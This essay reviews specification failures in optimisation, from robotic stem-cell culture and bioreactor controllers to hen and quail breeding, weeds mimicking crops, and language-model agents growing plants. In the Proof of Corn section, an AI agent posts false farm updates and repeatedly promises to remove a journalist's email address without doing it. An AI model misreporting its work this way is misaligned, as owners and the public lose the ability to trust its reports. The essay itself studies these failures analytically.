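In cell culture and bioreactor work, people chose the proxies, and no one has reported gaming. Breeding experiments with hens and quail, however, produced specification failures. Weeds have evolved to resemble crops under hand weeding, but the same effect from camera-guided machines in the field is still conjecture.

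### A robot that grows retinal cells

The retinal pigment epithelium, or RPE, is a layer of brown cells that nourishes the light-sensing cells of the eye. Its failure can lead to blindness. Surgeons have transplanted RPE grown from *induced pluripotent stem cells*, which are ordinary body cells that researchers have reset so they can become other types. Growing RPE takes weeks, and a small difference in handling can spoil a batch without anyone noticing until much later.

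In *Robotic search for optimal cell culture in regenerative medicine*, Kanda, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2022) used LabDroid, a humanoid laboratory robot, to search for the best conditions for turning stem cells into retinal pigment epithelium (RPE) cells. The robot tended 48 small wells of cells at a time. Stem cells that become RPE produce melanin and turn brown, so the team photographed each well on day 34 and scored it by the share of its area that brown cells covered.

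At first the robot followed the protocol that people use. It made no errors and every well produced some brown cells, but the average score was only 0.39. Kanda and colleagues suspect that skilled workers make movements that nobody has written down. If so, this was a small specification failure, because the robot correctly carried out incomplete instructions.

The team then had a program search for better values for seven settings, including the dose of one drug, the time an enzyme spent loosening the cells, and the force with which the robot's pipette washed them off the plate. These settings allow about 200 million combinations. The program used Bayesian optimisation, as AggieAI did on simulated lettuce, to choose settings for 48 wells in each of three rounds. In 111 days the robot tried 143 combinations, and the best well scored 0.91.

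Kanda and colleagues then repeated the five best combinations in three new wells each. The combinations' averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.81, compared with 0.43 for the original protocol. None matched the 0.91, as one would expect after picking the highest of many noisy results. The paper's headline figure, an 88% improvement, compares the best of the five with the original. The average of all five is 76% better, still a large gain.

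### Whether brown cells are good cells

Kanda and colleagues state that the score doesn't measure every aspect of the cells' quality. Before a transplant, a clinical team checks pigment, gene activity and secreted proteins, and accepts only cells that pass every test, so brown colour is required but not enough.

The researchers checked whether the robot's cells were really RPE by purifying them, growing them for another four weeks and running tests that the search had not used. Three genes typical of RPE were active. The cells secreted the proteins VEGF and PEDF, as RPE normally does. Staining also showed cells that contained both MITF, a protein central to RPE function, and ZO-1, a protein found in the tight seals between neighbouring cells.

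These tests are valuable because the search could not optimise for them. They show that the extra brown area didn't come from cells of the wrong type, but not that the new settings produced better cells than the old ones. Purification had also already removed some of the cells that the search produced.

A later study, with two of the same authors as the robot experiment, examined how an individual cell's colour relates to its gene activity. In *Pigmentation level of human iPSC-derived RPE*, Nakai-Futatsugi, Jin and colleagues (2024) photographed 2,304 stem-cell-derived RPE cells one at a time, then measured each cell's gene activity. The cells fell into four groups by gene activity, and every group contained both dark and pale cells. The table shows how strongly the activity of some genes correlated with darkness, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

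| Gene | Role | Correlation with darkness |
|---|---|---|
| CST3 | Blocks some protein breakdown; the highest of 28,047 genes | 0.565 |
| TYRP1 | Makes melanin | 0.458 |
| TYR | Makes melanin | 0.434 |
| CTSD | Works in the cell's waste-disposal system | 0.31 |
| RDH11 | Helps recycle a light-sensitive molecule needed for vision | 0.25 |
| RDH5 | Helps recycle the same molecule | 0.11 |

Squaring the correlation between colour and a gene's expression gives the share of variation they have in common. That share is about 19% for TYR, which makes the pigment, and about 1% for RDH5. Nakai-Futatsugi and colleagues suggest that colour is temporary. RPE cells darken when they fill the dish, turn pale when someone spreads them out again, and can darken after a transplant even if they were pale beforehand.

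The robot's score is still useful, because it mainly separates wells where many stem cells became RPE from wells where few did, while the 2024 study compared dark and pale cells that had already become RPE. But given the study's result, searching for ever darker cells would probably waste effort.

The crowding effect could also mislead a search. Some of the seven settings may affect how many cells survive the move to a new plate. A well that starts with more cells would fill up sooner and could be browner on day 34, even if the share of its cells that had become RPE was no larger. Counting all the cells in each well would reveal this. Kanda and colleagues would like to replace the pigment score with an index of cell quality based on gene activity. The index would also be a proxy, but crowding alone probably couldn't raise it.

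### Bacteria under a learned controller

Retinal cells stay in the robot's wells for about 40 days. Bacteria in a *chemostat*, a vessel with a constant inflow of food and outflow of culture, can keep dividing for hundreds of generations.

Manufacturers would like to grow two strains together, with each doing part of a chemical job, but the faster-growing strain tends to crowd out the other. In a simulation, Treloar, Fedorec and colleagues (2020), in *Deep reinforcement learning for the control of microbial co-cultures in bioreactors*, trained a controller to prevent this. One strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* needed the nutrient arginine and the other needed tryptophan. Every five minutes, the controller chose whether to supply each nutrient. Its reward was

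reward = 0.1 × [1 − ½ × (|N₁ − 20| / 20 + |N₂ − 30| / 30)]

where N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations in billions of cells per litre. The reward is highest, at 0.1, when the populations are exactly 20 and 30. Dividing each error by its target stops the larger population from dominating the score.

Over a simulated day of 288 steps, the highest possible total score is 28.8, and twenty trained controllers averaged 27.4. In another 96 runs with various starting populations and targets, the controller failed twice, both times when it had to raise the slower strain above the faster one from a very low start. These were failures of control rather than specification, because the controller's score was also low.

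The simulated controller received the true population sizes. In a real vessel, it would have to estimate them from a sensor reading. Treloar and colleagues assume the sensor would measure *fluorescence*, the light given off by cells that carry a glowing protein.

Suppose that a quarter of the first strain mutates and stops glowing. When the sensor reads 20 billion, the vessel holds about 26.7 billion. The controller earns the full reward of 0.1, but it would earn about 0.083 if the reward were based on the true populations. Making a glowing protein uses resources, so the dark mutants might grow slightly faster, which would increase the error.

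Treloar and colleagues warn that attempts to control microbes may lead to mutations, and note that a controller that keeps learning can adapt to changes in how the cells grow. But such a controller couldn't correct for the dark mutants in this example, because the readings it learns from would contain the same error as its reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 and five-minute steps, its effective horizon is also only 50 minutes, while a mutant could take days to spread.

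A reward closer to the goal would help. In another simulation, the two strains made ingredients that combined two to one into a product, and the controller was rewarded for the rate of production. It settled on a population ratio of 1.99, close to the ideal of 2. The simulation assumed that every cell keeps making its ingredient at a fixed rate. Real cells might not, but if they stopped, production would fall and the reward would fall with it.

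Lee, Morlock and colleagues (2025), in *Directing microbial co-culture composition using cybernetic control*, kept a live mixture of two bacteria, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas putida*, stable for seven days, or about 250 generations. They adjusted the temperature to favour one species or the other, using a conventional controller with no reinforcement learning, and estimated the mixture by combining indirect measurements with a model of the culture. Lee and colleagues note that the experiment ended before the cells could adapt to escape the control, so it shows that the method works for at least seven days but not what happens afterwards.

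### What goes wrong in autonomous laboratories

Most of the trouble in automated laboratories is more ordinary than mutation. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes overnight breakdowns, rather than specification failures, at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots make and test new materials. Racks jam, samples spill and ingredients run out. When the robots can't recover by themselves, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed.

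The A-Lab has also had a problem that is closer to specification. In 2023 its researchers reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. A laboratory that counts its discoveries needs a reliable test for them, because a fast robot with a weak test will quickly produce doubtful ones. The A-Lab doesn't work with living things, but a biology laboratory would face the same difficulty, and its samples would also change while it measured them.

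EcoBOT is a plant laboratory at Berkeley Lab, the national laboratory that helps run the A-Lab. A robotic arm manages more than 150 sterile growth chambers, and software estimates root growth and plant health from images. In one experiment, EcoBOT grew a small grass in different concentrations of copper. Its planning program selected the concentrations where the plant-growth model's predictions were least certain, which improved the model's accuracy by more than 30%.

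EcoBOT's planner chooses experiments for the information they will provide, rather than for the highest score as Kanda's did. Its objective therefore doesn't favour conditions that merely make plants look good in photographs. But the planner still depends on the images. If copper discoloured the roots and the software then missed some of them, the model would predict the wrong growth curve with high confidence.

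Berkeley Lab's researchers worry more about reproducibility, because slight differences in materials or handling can change a biological result. They report that five laboratories on three continents got matching results from the same plant and microbe experiment in the type of chamber EcoBOT uses. This is good evidence that the chambers are consistent, but it doesn't test the image software, which could make the same mistake in every laboratory.

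### You get what you screen for

Selection was producing specification failures long before laboratories had robots. Engineers who improve proteins by *directed evolution* have a rule that "you get what you screen for." They make many random variants of a gene, test the resulting proteins, keep the best and repeat.

Suppose a company wants an enzyme that breaks down a stain at 30 °C. Testing thousands of variants on real stains is slow, so its engineers use a dye that changes colour when an enzyme cuts it. Each round keeps the variants with the highest scores, and some mutations improve only the enzyme's fit to the dye. After several rounds, the engineers may have an enzyme that cuts the dye very well but is no better at removing the stain. The usual precaution is to retest the winners on the real task, much as Kanda and colleagues tested their cells for more than colour.

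Animal breeders select in the same way, though over years. A breeder who wants more eggs can record how many each hen lays and breed from the best layers. But farms keep hens together, and hens peck each other, sometimes to death. A hen's record doesn't show how many fewer eggs her cagemates lay because of her.

### Selecting hens by the cage

William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, began an experiment in 1982 that made the cage the unit of selection. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes how he housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a whole. The table shows the change over four generations of hens with untrimmed beaks.

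| Annual result in group cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. If the later hens had survived for 348 days but laid at the old rate, they would have produced about 181 eggs each. Their death rate was close to the 9.1% among unselected hens living alone, so fighting had almost stopped causing deaths.

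That experiment had no line of individually selected hens for comparison. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) summarises a later test that had one. The researchers compared the group-selected hens with unselected hens from the same original stock and with a newer sample of the commercial line, which the breeding company had kept selecting for output in single-bird cages.

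| Line | Eggs in single-bird cages | Eggs in 12-bird cages | Deaths in 12-bird cages by 58 weeks of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Most | Fewer than group-selected | 89% |
| Group-selected | Second | Most | 20% |
| Unselected | Fewest | Fewer than group-selected | 54% |

The commercial hens laid best when housed alone. In a cage of twelve, only one or two of them survived on average, compared with nine or ten of the group-selected hens. A breeder who looked only at single-bird records would have chosen the worst line for a group cage.

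Ordinary farms trim beaks and dim the lights to reduce pecking. The test did neither, so its figures exaggerate what happened on those farms. It also compared only one line of each kind, so genetic differences that arose by chance could explain part of the gap. But chance is unlikely to explain most of it, given how completely the ranking reversed and how large the difference in deaths was.

### Why individual records mislead

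Muir and colleagues explain the result with a theory from the geneticist Bruce Griffing. An animal's genes have a *direct effect* on its own performance and a *social effect* on each of its companions. In a cage of n animals,

effect on the cage's total = direct effect + (n − 1) × social effect

Suppose a gene makes a hen more aggressive at the feeder, so that she lays 10 more eggs a year while each of her 11 cagemates lays 3 fewer. The cage as a whole therefore produces 23 fewer eggs a year. The gene spreads if breeders select hens by their individual records, but it disappears if they select whole cages by total output.

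Breeders of the commercial hens recorded egg output in single-bird cages, where a hen can't gain anything by bullying. Aggression probably increased because some of the genes that raise output also make hens worse cagemates, and nothing in the records counted against it. By measuring eggs laid alone, the breeders chose a poor proxy for eggs laid in a group.

A quail experiment comes closer to gaming, because the birds did compete. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, a study of rabbits, describes the experiment. Researchers restricted the quails' access to food and bred two lines for weight at six weeks, selecting one on direct effects alone and the other on direct and social effects together. Over 23 rounds of selection, the line selected on both gained 0.52 g per round (± 0.25). The line selected on direct effects alone gained no weight, and its deaths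 rose by 0.32 per round (± 0.15).

Selection had favoured birds that did well at their companions' expense, and as the birds became worse companions to one another, the gains cancelled out. The breeders wanted heavier quail, but their optimiser improved its score in a way that led to more deaths. The margins of error are wide, but a second experiment on the same population gave a similar result.

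Muir and colleagues report that the second experiment used the same scoring method for two groups of quail and changed only which birds shared a cage. One group lived with half-siblings and the other in a random mixture. Selection for weight worked about ten times better among the relatives, and 6.6% of them died from fighting and cannibalism, compared with 8.5% in the mixed cages. Housing relatives together repaired the specification because a bird that bullied its half-siblings lowered the records of birds that carried many of the same genes, which made its family less likely to be chosen.

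The same pattern appears in very different species. According to the review *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, selecting whole groups changed the population size of flour beetles and the leaf area of *Arabidopsis*, a small laboratory plant, while selecting individuals changed neither.

A cage's egg record is still a proxy for what people want from a hen house. It counts a dead hen as a loss, which is a big improvement, but it doesn't measure whether the surviving hens can dust-bathe, roost or nest. Muir and colleagues suggest that calmer birds might allow farmers to keep hens more densely. If farmers did that, breeding would have reduced deaths but left the hens with less room for these behaviours.

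### Weeds that look like rice

Unlike a breeder, a farmer who weeds by hand selects unintentionally, because the weeds that look most like the crop are the most likely to stay in the ground and set seed. Biologists call the result *Vavilovian mimicry*, after the Russian plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov. According to McElroy's *Vavilovian Mimicry*, it requires a model (the crop), a mimic (the weed) and an operator (a person, animal or machine) that tells them apart.

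Barnyard grass in Chinese rice paddies is the best-documented case. The common form sprawls and has red stems, while the mimic grows upright with green stems, like rice. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, an account by one of the researchers, describes how the team grew more than 800 samples from across China in an experimental paddy, with three replicates of each, to record which resembled rice.

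The team then compared the genomes of the two forms and found that the mimic split from the common form around 1,000 years ago. The parts of the mimic's genome that show signs of selection include a gene that controls how widely the shoots spread. According to *Hiding in plain sight*, a WashU article about the study, the population around the Yangtze River was growing fast at the time, and a quick-maturing rice had made two harvests a year possible. Farmers may well have weeded more thoroughly as a result.

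There is strong evidence that the weed evolved to resemble rice, but only circumstantial evidence that hand weeding caused it, because nobody can repeat the last thousand years as an experiment. Crowding among rice plants might also favour upright growth, though it wouldn't so easily explain the green stems. Kenneth Olsen, who co-wrote the study, notes that the mimic has never spread widely in the southern United States, even though barnyard grass is a serious weed there. He suspects this is because American rice farmers use machines instead of picking out weeds by eye.

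Weeds can mimic more than a crop's appearance. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* notes that false flax, a weed of flax fields, resembles flax in ripening time and seed size as well as in appearance. A farmer who cleans seed with a sieve can't remove weed seeds the same size as the crop's, and ends up sowing them again.

### Cameras that select weeds

Camera-guided weeders bring selection by appearance back to mechanised farms. In *Opportunities and constraints for image-based weed recognition in large-scale production systems* (2024), Guy Coleman, then a doctoral student at the University of Sydney, reported the first experimental evidence that weeds could respond to this selection. He selected annual ryegrass, a major weed of wheat, for resemblance to wheat. After two generations the plants' shape had become more like that of wheat, with a heritability of 0.43.

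Heritability links the parents that survive to the offspring they produce:

change in the next generation = heritability × difference between the selected parents and the whole population

If the selected ryegrass plants scored 10 points above average on a scale of resemblance to wheat, their offspring would score about 4.3 points above average. That is enough for rapid change if selection is strong and continues.

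Coleman's team used software that classifies a plant as wheat or ryegrass, according to GROW's *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection*, an article for farmers. The selection took place in a greenhouse, where researchers could choose which plants bred. No one seems to have shown that a camera-guided sprayer has produced crop mimics in a field, where many weeds survive for reasons unrelated to their appearance, such as growing under a crop leaf.

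An invented example shows how quickly it could happen under favourable conditions. Suppose that 1% of the ryegrass in a field has a wheat-like form that breeds true. A sprayer misses 20% of the wheat-like plants and 5% of the others. The ratio of wheat-like plants to ordinary ones then quadruples each season:

| After season | Wheat-like share of surviving ryegrass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 14% |
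| 3 | 39% |
| 4 | 72% |

In reality the change would be slower, because old seeds in the soil would keep producing ordinary plants and ryegrass wouldn't breed true. The farmer would also get little warning, because the sprayer's log doesn't record the weeds it misses. The farmer might see only that the sprayer was saving more herbicide each year.

Coleman sees no reason why algorithms shouldn't produce mimics if hand weeding did, and argues that farmers will use the machines more often and over much larger areas. Eugene Law, a weed ecologist at Ohio State University, is more optimistic. He told GROW that computers don't get tired or bored, and that infrared and other sensors can detect differences people can't see.

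Law is probably right that a machine with more sensors would be harder to fool, but its consistency could be a disadvantage. Thousands of sprayers with the same software make the same mistake, unlike people weeding by hand, so a weed that escapes on one farm can escape on all of them. The weed might not look like wheat to a person. If the software relies on a single cue as a shortcut, as some plant-disease classifiers do, a weed would only have to change that cue.

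Manufacturers can retrain the software on new photographs of the mimics, a response that weeds evolving under hand weeding never faced. This could enable the software to recognize them within a season, provided that somebody notices the mimics and the cameras can still detect some difference between them and the wheat. Farmers could also raise the spray sensitivity, but that would use more herbicide and might kill some wheat.

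SCI's *Genetic colouring could unlock robotic weeding* reports on another proposal, which is to make newly domesticated crops look unusual so that robots can tell them from their wild relatives. Dana MacGregor, a weed geneticist at Rothamsted Research in England, called it an interesting idea but doubted that it would last, because many of the suggested changes involve a single gene and weeds can easily overcome those. A wild relative that can cross with the crop might acquire the gene from it.

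Coleman advises against relying on one algorithm for everything. If the same software guides both a hoe and a sprayer, a weed that the software misses escapes both. In the invented example, a second treatment that killed 90% of both forms would leave far fewer weeds, but the wheat-like share would still rise just as fast. To stop that rise, the farmer would need seasons in which a weed's appearance didn't affect its survival, such as seasons when the whole field is sprayed.

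Researchers could look for early signs that weeds are adapting to a sprayer's detector before the sprayer fails. They could collect ryegrass seed from fields with several years of camera-guided spraying and from neighbouring fields with broadcast spraying, grow both sets under the same conditions, and run the sprayer's software on the seedlings. If the software missed more of the seedlings from the camera-sprayed fields across many pairs of fields, the weeds would have begun to adapt to the detector.

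## Language-model agents put in charge of crops

Breeders and greenhouse engineers give their optimisers a number to raise, such as eggs per cage or profit per square metre. The owner of a language model can instead write an instruction such as "keep this tomato plant healthy", connect the model to a lamp and a pump, and leave it to work out what a healthy plant needs.

Hobbyists and researchers have put language-model agents in charge of a tomato plant, a plot of sweet corn and several hundred simulated greenhouse campaigns. None of them reports an agent gaming its instructions. Most of the problems were plain errors, including false statements and broken promises, but some were costs and harms that the instructions may have left out.

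### What a written instruction leaves unsaid

A reward function includes only what its designer remembered to put in it. The maize controller with free nitrogen, for example, applied far more than the crop could use. A language model would probably stop much sooner, even if its owner never mentioned fertiliser pollution, because its training data covers the subject.

The owner can't inspect a specification that is mostly implicit in the model. Anyone can look up the lettuce controllers' humidity penalty and check whether it is too small. An agent told to keep a plant healthy also has to weigh damp air against heating, but nobody has written down how much weight it gives each, and the weights may differ from one decision to the next.

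An owner who gives the agent a written instruction also has no reward score to check against the crop. When a controller earns a high reward and the crop dies, something is clearly wrong with the reward or the simulator. With a written instruction, somebody has to judge whether the agent did what it was told, and the easiest evidence to find is often the agent's own report.

### The loop from sensor to pump

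In the best-known of these projects, the developer Martin DeVido put Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a tomato plant named Sol. *Claude is growing a tomato plant* describes how Claude checked the temperature, humidity, CO₂, soil moisture and a camera view of the plant about every 30 minutes, then decided whether to run the grow light, heat mat, fan or water pump. In one cycle, it compared readings from two moisture probes and gave the plant 200 ml of water.

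Over a hundred days, the readings would soon exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. *CLAUDE + SOL*, by DeVido (@d33v33d0), explains that he gave Claude a "sleep" tool to end each cycle. Claude used it to set the length of the pause and summarise what it had observed and done, and the program then deleted everything else from that cycle. Claude therefore chose which past observations its later decisions could draw on. If it wrote "leaves fine" and left out one yellowing leaf, it would have no record of that leaf when a second turned yellow.

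Half an hour is a long time for a heater or pump to be stuck on. In *The Agent Goes Autonomous* (2026), another hobbyist describes a script that calls Claude every 15 minutes to read the sensors, check the equipment and write a log entry. The hobbyist later had an ordinary program switch the heater, with Claude supervising on a slower cycle. The fail-safe worked when a microcontroller went down for seven hours.

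That heater also shows why it helps to measure more than one thing. It overloaded its smart plug, which crashed about once an hour. Limiting the heater to 1,250 watts stopped the crashes and kept the temperature right, but the share of time with acceptable humidity fell from 96.7% to 52% because the heater dried the air. The project also scored humidity, so the problem showed up within a day. On temperature alone, the repair would have looked like a complete success.

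*Clawrophyll* (Arduino Project Hub, 2026) presents a potted cedar with an agent that works within limits set by the board's firmware. The model can't override a firmware cap on the pump, but it can misread a prompt instruction such as "don't overwater" or give other considerations more weight.

### One tomato plant for 100 days

DeVido's rule was that nobody would step in to save Sol, the tomato plant. Sol survived for 100 days and bore fruit. Anthropic's *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026), the announcement of a talk by DeVido at the company's developer conference, mentions a crash on day 30 and a "guardian" program for recovering from failures, but doesn't describe the crash. If the guardian restarted the system, then Sol's survival was partly due to a simple program that needed no language model.

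The rule against human help made sense for an experiment, since otherwise Sol might have survived only because DeVido was paying attention. It would be a bad rule for a farm, because a grower would want a call from an agent that can't fix a broken pump.

One surviving plant shows that the arrangement can work, but it is little evidence of how often it does. A system that kept only 5% of its plants alive could still succeed on a single attempt. People could follow Sol live before anyone knew the outcome, so at least this success wasn't picked out afterwards.

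A single plant also can't show what Claude added. *100 days*, a web page about the project, points out that Sol grew in a controlled tent, away from wind and pests. A timer on the lamp and a pump that runs whenever the soil is dry might have done just as well there. To find out, someone could set up several dozen identical tents and randomly assign each to Claude, to a timer and moisture switch, or to an experienced gardener. A person who didn't know the assignments would then weigh the fruit.

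DeVido also reports that Claude wrote "I love you" at the end, and the conference announcement promised "emergent care behavior". An affectionate message is a very poor proxy for good plant care.

### Sweet corn for Union Square

Proof of Corn was more ambitious, and its agent had no pump or lamp to control. The project began when Fred Wilson, an investor, argued that AI can write code but can't affect the physical world. In January 2026 the entrepreneur Seth Goldstein set up a Claude agent called Farmer Fred to prove him wrong. *Can AI Grow Corn?* (Xu, 2026) reports that the agent was to recruit enough farmers, truckers and market staff to sell 80-day sweet corn at New York's Union Square Greenmarket by 2 August. Its written constitution included phrases such as "regenerative agriculture" and "global citizenship".

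By spring the agent had emailed farmers and research institutes, carried out more than a hundred daily checks and spent $12.99 on a web domain. Dan Nelson, who works his family's farm in Iowa, finished planting on 22 May. The corn needed 80 days to ripen, so it would be ready on 10 August, more than a week after the deadline. To meet the deadline, the seed had to be planted by 14 May, or earlier to allow for the drive to New York. By June the agent was working towards a harvest on 8 August.

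It isn't clear whether any corn reached Union Square. Even if some did, that wouldn't settle the argument with Wilson, because people did the farming and Goldstein was copied on every email to Xu. The agent told her that the corn "still needs human hands."

In the first half of June the agent checked on the project every six hours. It repeatedly gave top priority to a question from Nelson about monitoring equipment, but took no action. It explained these decisions by citing principles, chiefly "fiduciary duty". On 12 June it cited fiduciary duty as a reason to reply to Nelson immediately, and a day later as a reason why no new action was needed. Because the principle could justify either decision, it was no help in choosing between them. The agent also lost track of how long the question had been waiting, estimating more than eight days on 12 June and more than five on 14 June.

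Meanwhile, its public posts did not match what was happening on the farm. On 8 June it announced on X that the soil had reached 65 °F (18 °C) and it was time to plant. On 12 June it gave the soil temperature as 55 °F (13 °C) and said that it had been walking the plot every morning and that the seeds were waiting in its truck. The corn had already been in the ground for three weeks. In one post, the agent even said Wilson was betting that it would succeed.

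Whether these posts were a specification failure depends on what Goldstein asked for. If he asked for news of the project, they were plain errors, perhaps because the routine that wrote them never received the planting date. If he asked only for posts in the voice of a farmer, they would be a specification failure, because the agent did that rather well but the instruction didn't require the posts to be true.

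### Three promises to remove an email address

Xu noticed that the agent's website displayed her email address and asked the agent to take it down. The agent promised three times to do so, but traces of her contact information remained.

Under the four-question test, the broken promises fail the first question and count as plain error, because the agent didn't do what it had agreed to do. The answer may be different for the address, because the agent may have been unable to edit the website. In that case, it should have told her so.

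Publishing the address in the first place looks more like a missing term in the specification. A project that wants to show its work in public has a reason to display its correspondence, but the harm falls on the people who write in. If nobody told the agent or the website's software to protect them, the system followed a specification that left them out. Claude's common sense should have helped, since it surely includes the fact that people don't like having their email addresses published. It didn't help enough, either because the question never came up in the model's reasoning or because a simpler program published the address.

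### A year of experiments in four greenhouses

Neither Sol nor Farmer Fred had a baseline for comparison. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) tested language models against a numerical optimiser in simulation, using the greenhouse model behind GreenLight-Gym. An agent runs four compartments of 96 m² for a year. Each crop occupies a compartment for 180 days, plus two days for cleaning, and no crop can start after day 183. The agent can't change a crop's settings after planting, and it gets nothing for a crop it stops early.

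For each crop the agent chooses six settings, which are the day and night temperatures, the CO₂ target, the hours of lamp light and two limits that control the vents. At the end of the year it recommends one set of six. The evaluator then simulates that recommendation in three years of weather the agent has never seen, with one crop planted in January and one in July of each year. The score is the average of

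margin = harvest revenue − electricity − heat − CO₂ − planting − cleaning − daily overhead

The agent receives this rule in words but never sees its score. The plant variety and the building differ at each of the 48 test sites, and the agent has to learn about them from its own crops. In one version it can read eight kinds of measurement while the crops grow, and in the other it sees only each crop's totals at the end. Both versions continue from the same first planting, so any difference between them comes from the extra readings or from chance.

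Ding and Feng tested three low-cost models against a Bayesian optimisation baseline. The baseline used a standard grower's setting for its first crop, started with a statistical model fitted on other simulated sites, and searched only near the best settings it had tried so far. The table gives average scores in euros per m².

| Method | Before any experiments | After a year, with readings during growth | After a year, with final totals only |
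|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | – | 33.62 | 34.34 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 | 30.38 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 | 29.24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 | 28.31 |
| Standard grower's setting | 29.34 | 29.34 | 29.34 |

After a year of experiments, the language models did about as well as a setting that required none. They finished €3.99 to €5.60 below the optimiser. They all improved on their first guesses, though only DeepSeek's improvement was statistically significant.

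These models were given the rule and scored poorly on it, so this was weak performance rather than a specification failure. The result still matters to anyone who wants to replace a reward with an instruction, because giving the models the goal didn't make them good at reaching it.

### Where the gap came from

The optimiser's head start accounts for about 71% of the final gap for DeepSeek, whose first guess was €3.98 below the grower's setting. The share is about 53% for MiMo and 25% for GLM. GLM started almost level with the optimiser but then learned much less from its crops.

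The models also recommended more heat than the optimiser (147 to 160 kWh per m² for each crop, compared with 95) and less lamp light (78 to 91 kWh, compared with 116). The paper describes the prices as hidden in some places and public in another, so it's hard to say whether a model could have predicted that this combination would be poor value.

Still, general knowledge of greenhouses probably kept the language models from making some terrible early choices. They weren't given the grower's setting, yet they finished between €1.32 below it and €0.28 above it on the test sites. In a pilot on eight other sites, a plain Bayesian optimiser that also lacked the grower's setting finished €7.30 below it. The comparison is rough because the sites differ.

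The size of the gap is less certain than the table suggests. In the first run, a programming error passed the settings to the optimiser's software in the wrong order, and GLM's gap was only €1.43, which wasn't statistically significant. Ding and Feng corrected the error, reran the optimiser under rules they had fixed in advance, and published both sets of results. The gap also depends on the simulated building. On 16 sites where they let more heat pass through the side walls, it shrank to €2.19 for DeepSeek and €0.90 for GLM, and MiMo beat the optimiser by €0.30. The simulator isn't calibrated to a real greenhouse and failed an outside check on temperature and humidity. The study is therefore some evidence of how these models plan experiments, but little evidence of how well they would grow a crop.

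### Readings that changed nothing

The models mostly ran the greenhouse in two batches. In 94% to 100% of the campaigns where they could read measurements during growth, they waited for the first crops to finish before planting anything new. Before then, they read a sensor channel only about six to eight times on average. The models stopped only one crop early across all the campaigns.

The timetable provides a good reason for this, although it looks like neglect. An agent that plants all four compartments on day 0 can replant them all on day 182, for a total of eight crops. If it holds two compartments back until mid-season, those crops finish too late for a second planting, and the total drops to six. Acting on early readings therefore means running a quarter fewer experiments that year, unless the agent stops a crop and loses the income from it.

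The optimiser did hold two compartments back and used the early readings to choose what to plant in them. It scored €0.72 lower with the readings than without, a difference that could easily be chance. None of the four methods benefited from the readings, and the confidence intervals make a benefit of more than about €0.50 unlikely for any of them. The models ignored the readings, but there is no evidence that this lowered their scores.

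The models weren't especially bad at interpreting their final results either. Ding and Feng had each model, and the optimiser's statistical method, make a fresh recommendation from the evidence in 64 campaigns. The statistical method improved the recommendations by an average of €0.85, which wasn't statistically significant and is far less than the gap. Most of the gap probably came from earlier, when the models chose what to plant.

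Other studies disagree about whether language models learn from experiments. Gupta, Hartford and Liu, in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, gave models the results of genetic and molecular experiments, then randomly shuffled them. The models did just as well with the shuffled results, so they can't have been learning from the real ones. Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), at the biotech company Owkin, ran 800 replicated experiments in which an agent searched for genetic or chemical changes that alter how cells look. The agent made 53.4% more discoveries per feature with feedback than without.

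The models and tasks differ, so both results may be right. The SlowLab models' results fall between the two. Their small improvements over a year could have come from the crop totals or just from seeing the problem a second time. The shuffling test would help here too, because a model that did equally well with another site's totals would not have learned anything from its own greenhouse.

### What common sense can't supply

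A language model's general knowledge covers what almost every grower wants, which removes part of the specification problem. Nobody had to tell Claude that a tomato plant shouldn't dry out. General knowledge doesn't include facts about a particular owner, such as what they will pay for a tomato, whether 2 August is a firm deadline or how much they will leave unchecked.

Cost is the easiest of these to overlook. Calling a model every 30 minutes for 100 days takes at least 4,800 calls. The models in SlowLab cost between $0.0006 and $0.0013 a call, so the calls for one plant would cost between $3 and $6. With a model ten times as expensive, they would cost $30 or more, not including the lamp. This is no failure for DeVido, who wasn't trying to grow cheap tomatoes. Semafor reports that he pays for his later tomato-growing system with the proceeds of a meme coin that fans created, which had reached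 a market value of $1 million. A commercial grower who gave the same instruction would want to include a spending limit, because without one nothing in the instruction would lead the agent to skip a check when the plant is obviously fine.

Honesty is a harder problem, because an owner who instructs an agent in words also tends to learn the results from what the agent says. Nelson could see that the corn was in the ground, but someone who followed the project only on X would have believed the seeds were still in a truck. Telling the agent to be truthful might help a little, but checking its reports against something it doesn't write, such as a dated photograph of the field or a seed receipt, would help more.

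Better models may fix false reports and badly planned experiments if these are failures of ability, as they may well be in SlowLab, which tested only cheap models. Better models might also ask about costs and deadlines before they start. But the owner's answers would themselves be a specification, with prices, limits and dates much like those in a reward function.

Researchers could use SlowLab to measure how much of this a model supplies by itself. They could give it the same sites twice, once with the full margin formula and once with only the instruction to grow a good crop, and compare how much heat and light it used. The whole original study cost $18.70 in model fees.

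## Do these cases carry over to other embodied agents?

An *embodied agent* is an AI system that acts on the physical world through a machine, such as a robot arm, a delivery cart or the heaters in a greenhouse. Farm machines are only one kind, and a household robot has no weed seedbank to worry about. The argument for learning from farms anyway has four steps:

1. An embodied agent can observe its goal only through sensors, and some of the results arrive late.
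2. What its proxy leaves out is often slow to appear, impossible to undo, or harmful to someone other than the operator.
3. Stronger optimisation widens the gap between the proxy and the goal.
4. So people who set goals for embodied agents need delayed measurements, explicit limits and the means to correct the machine.

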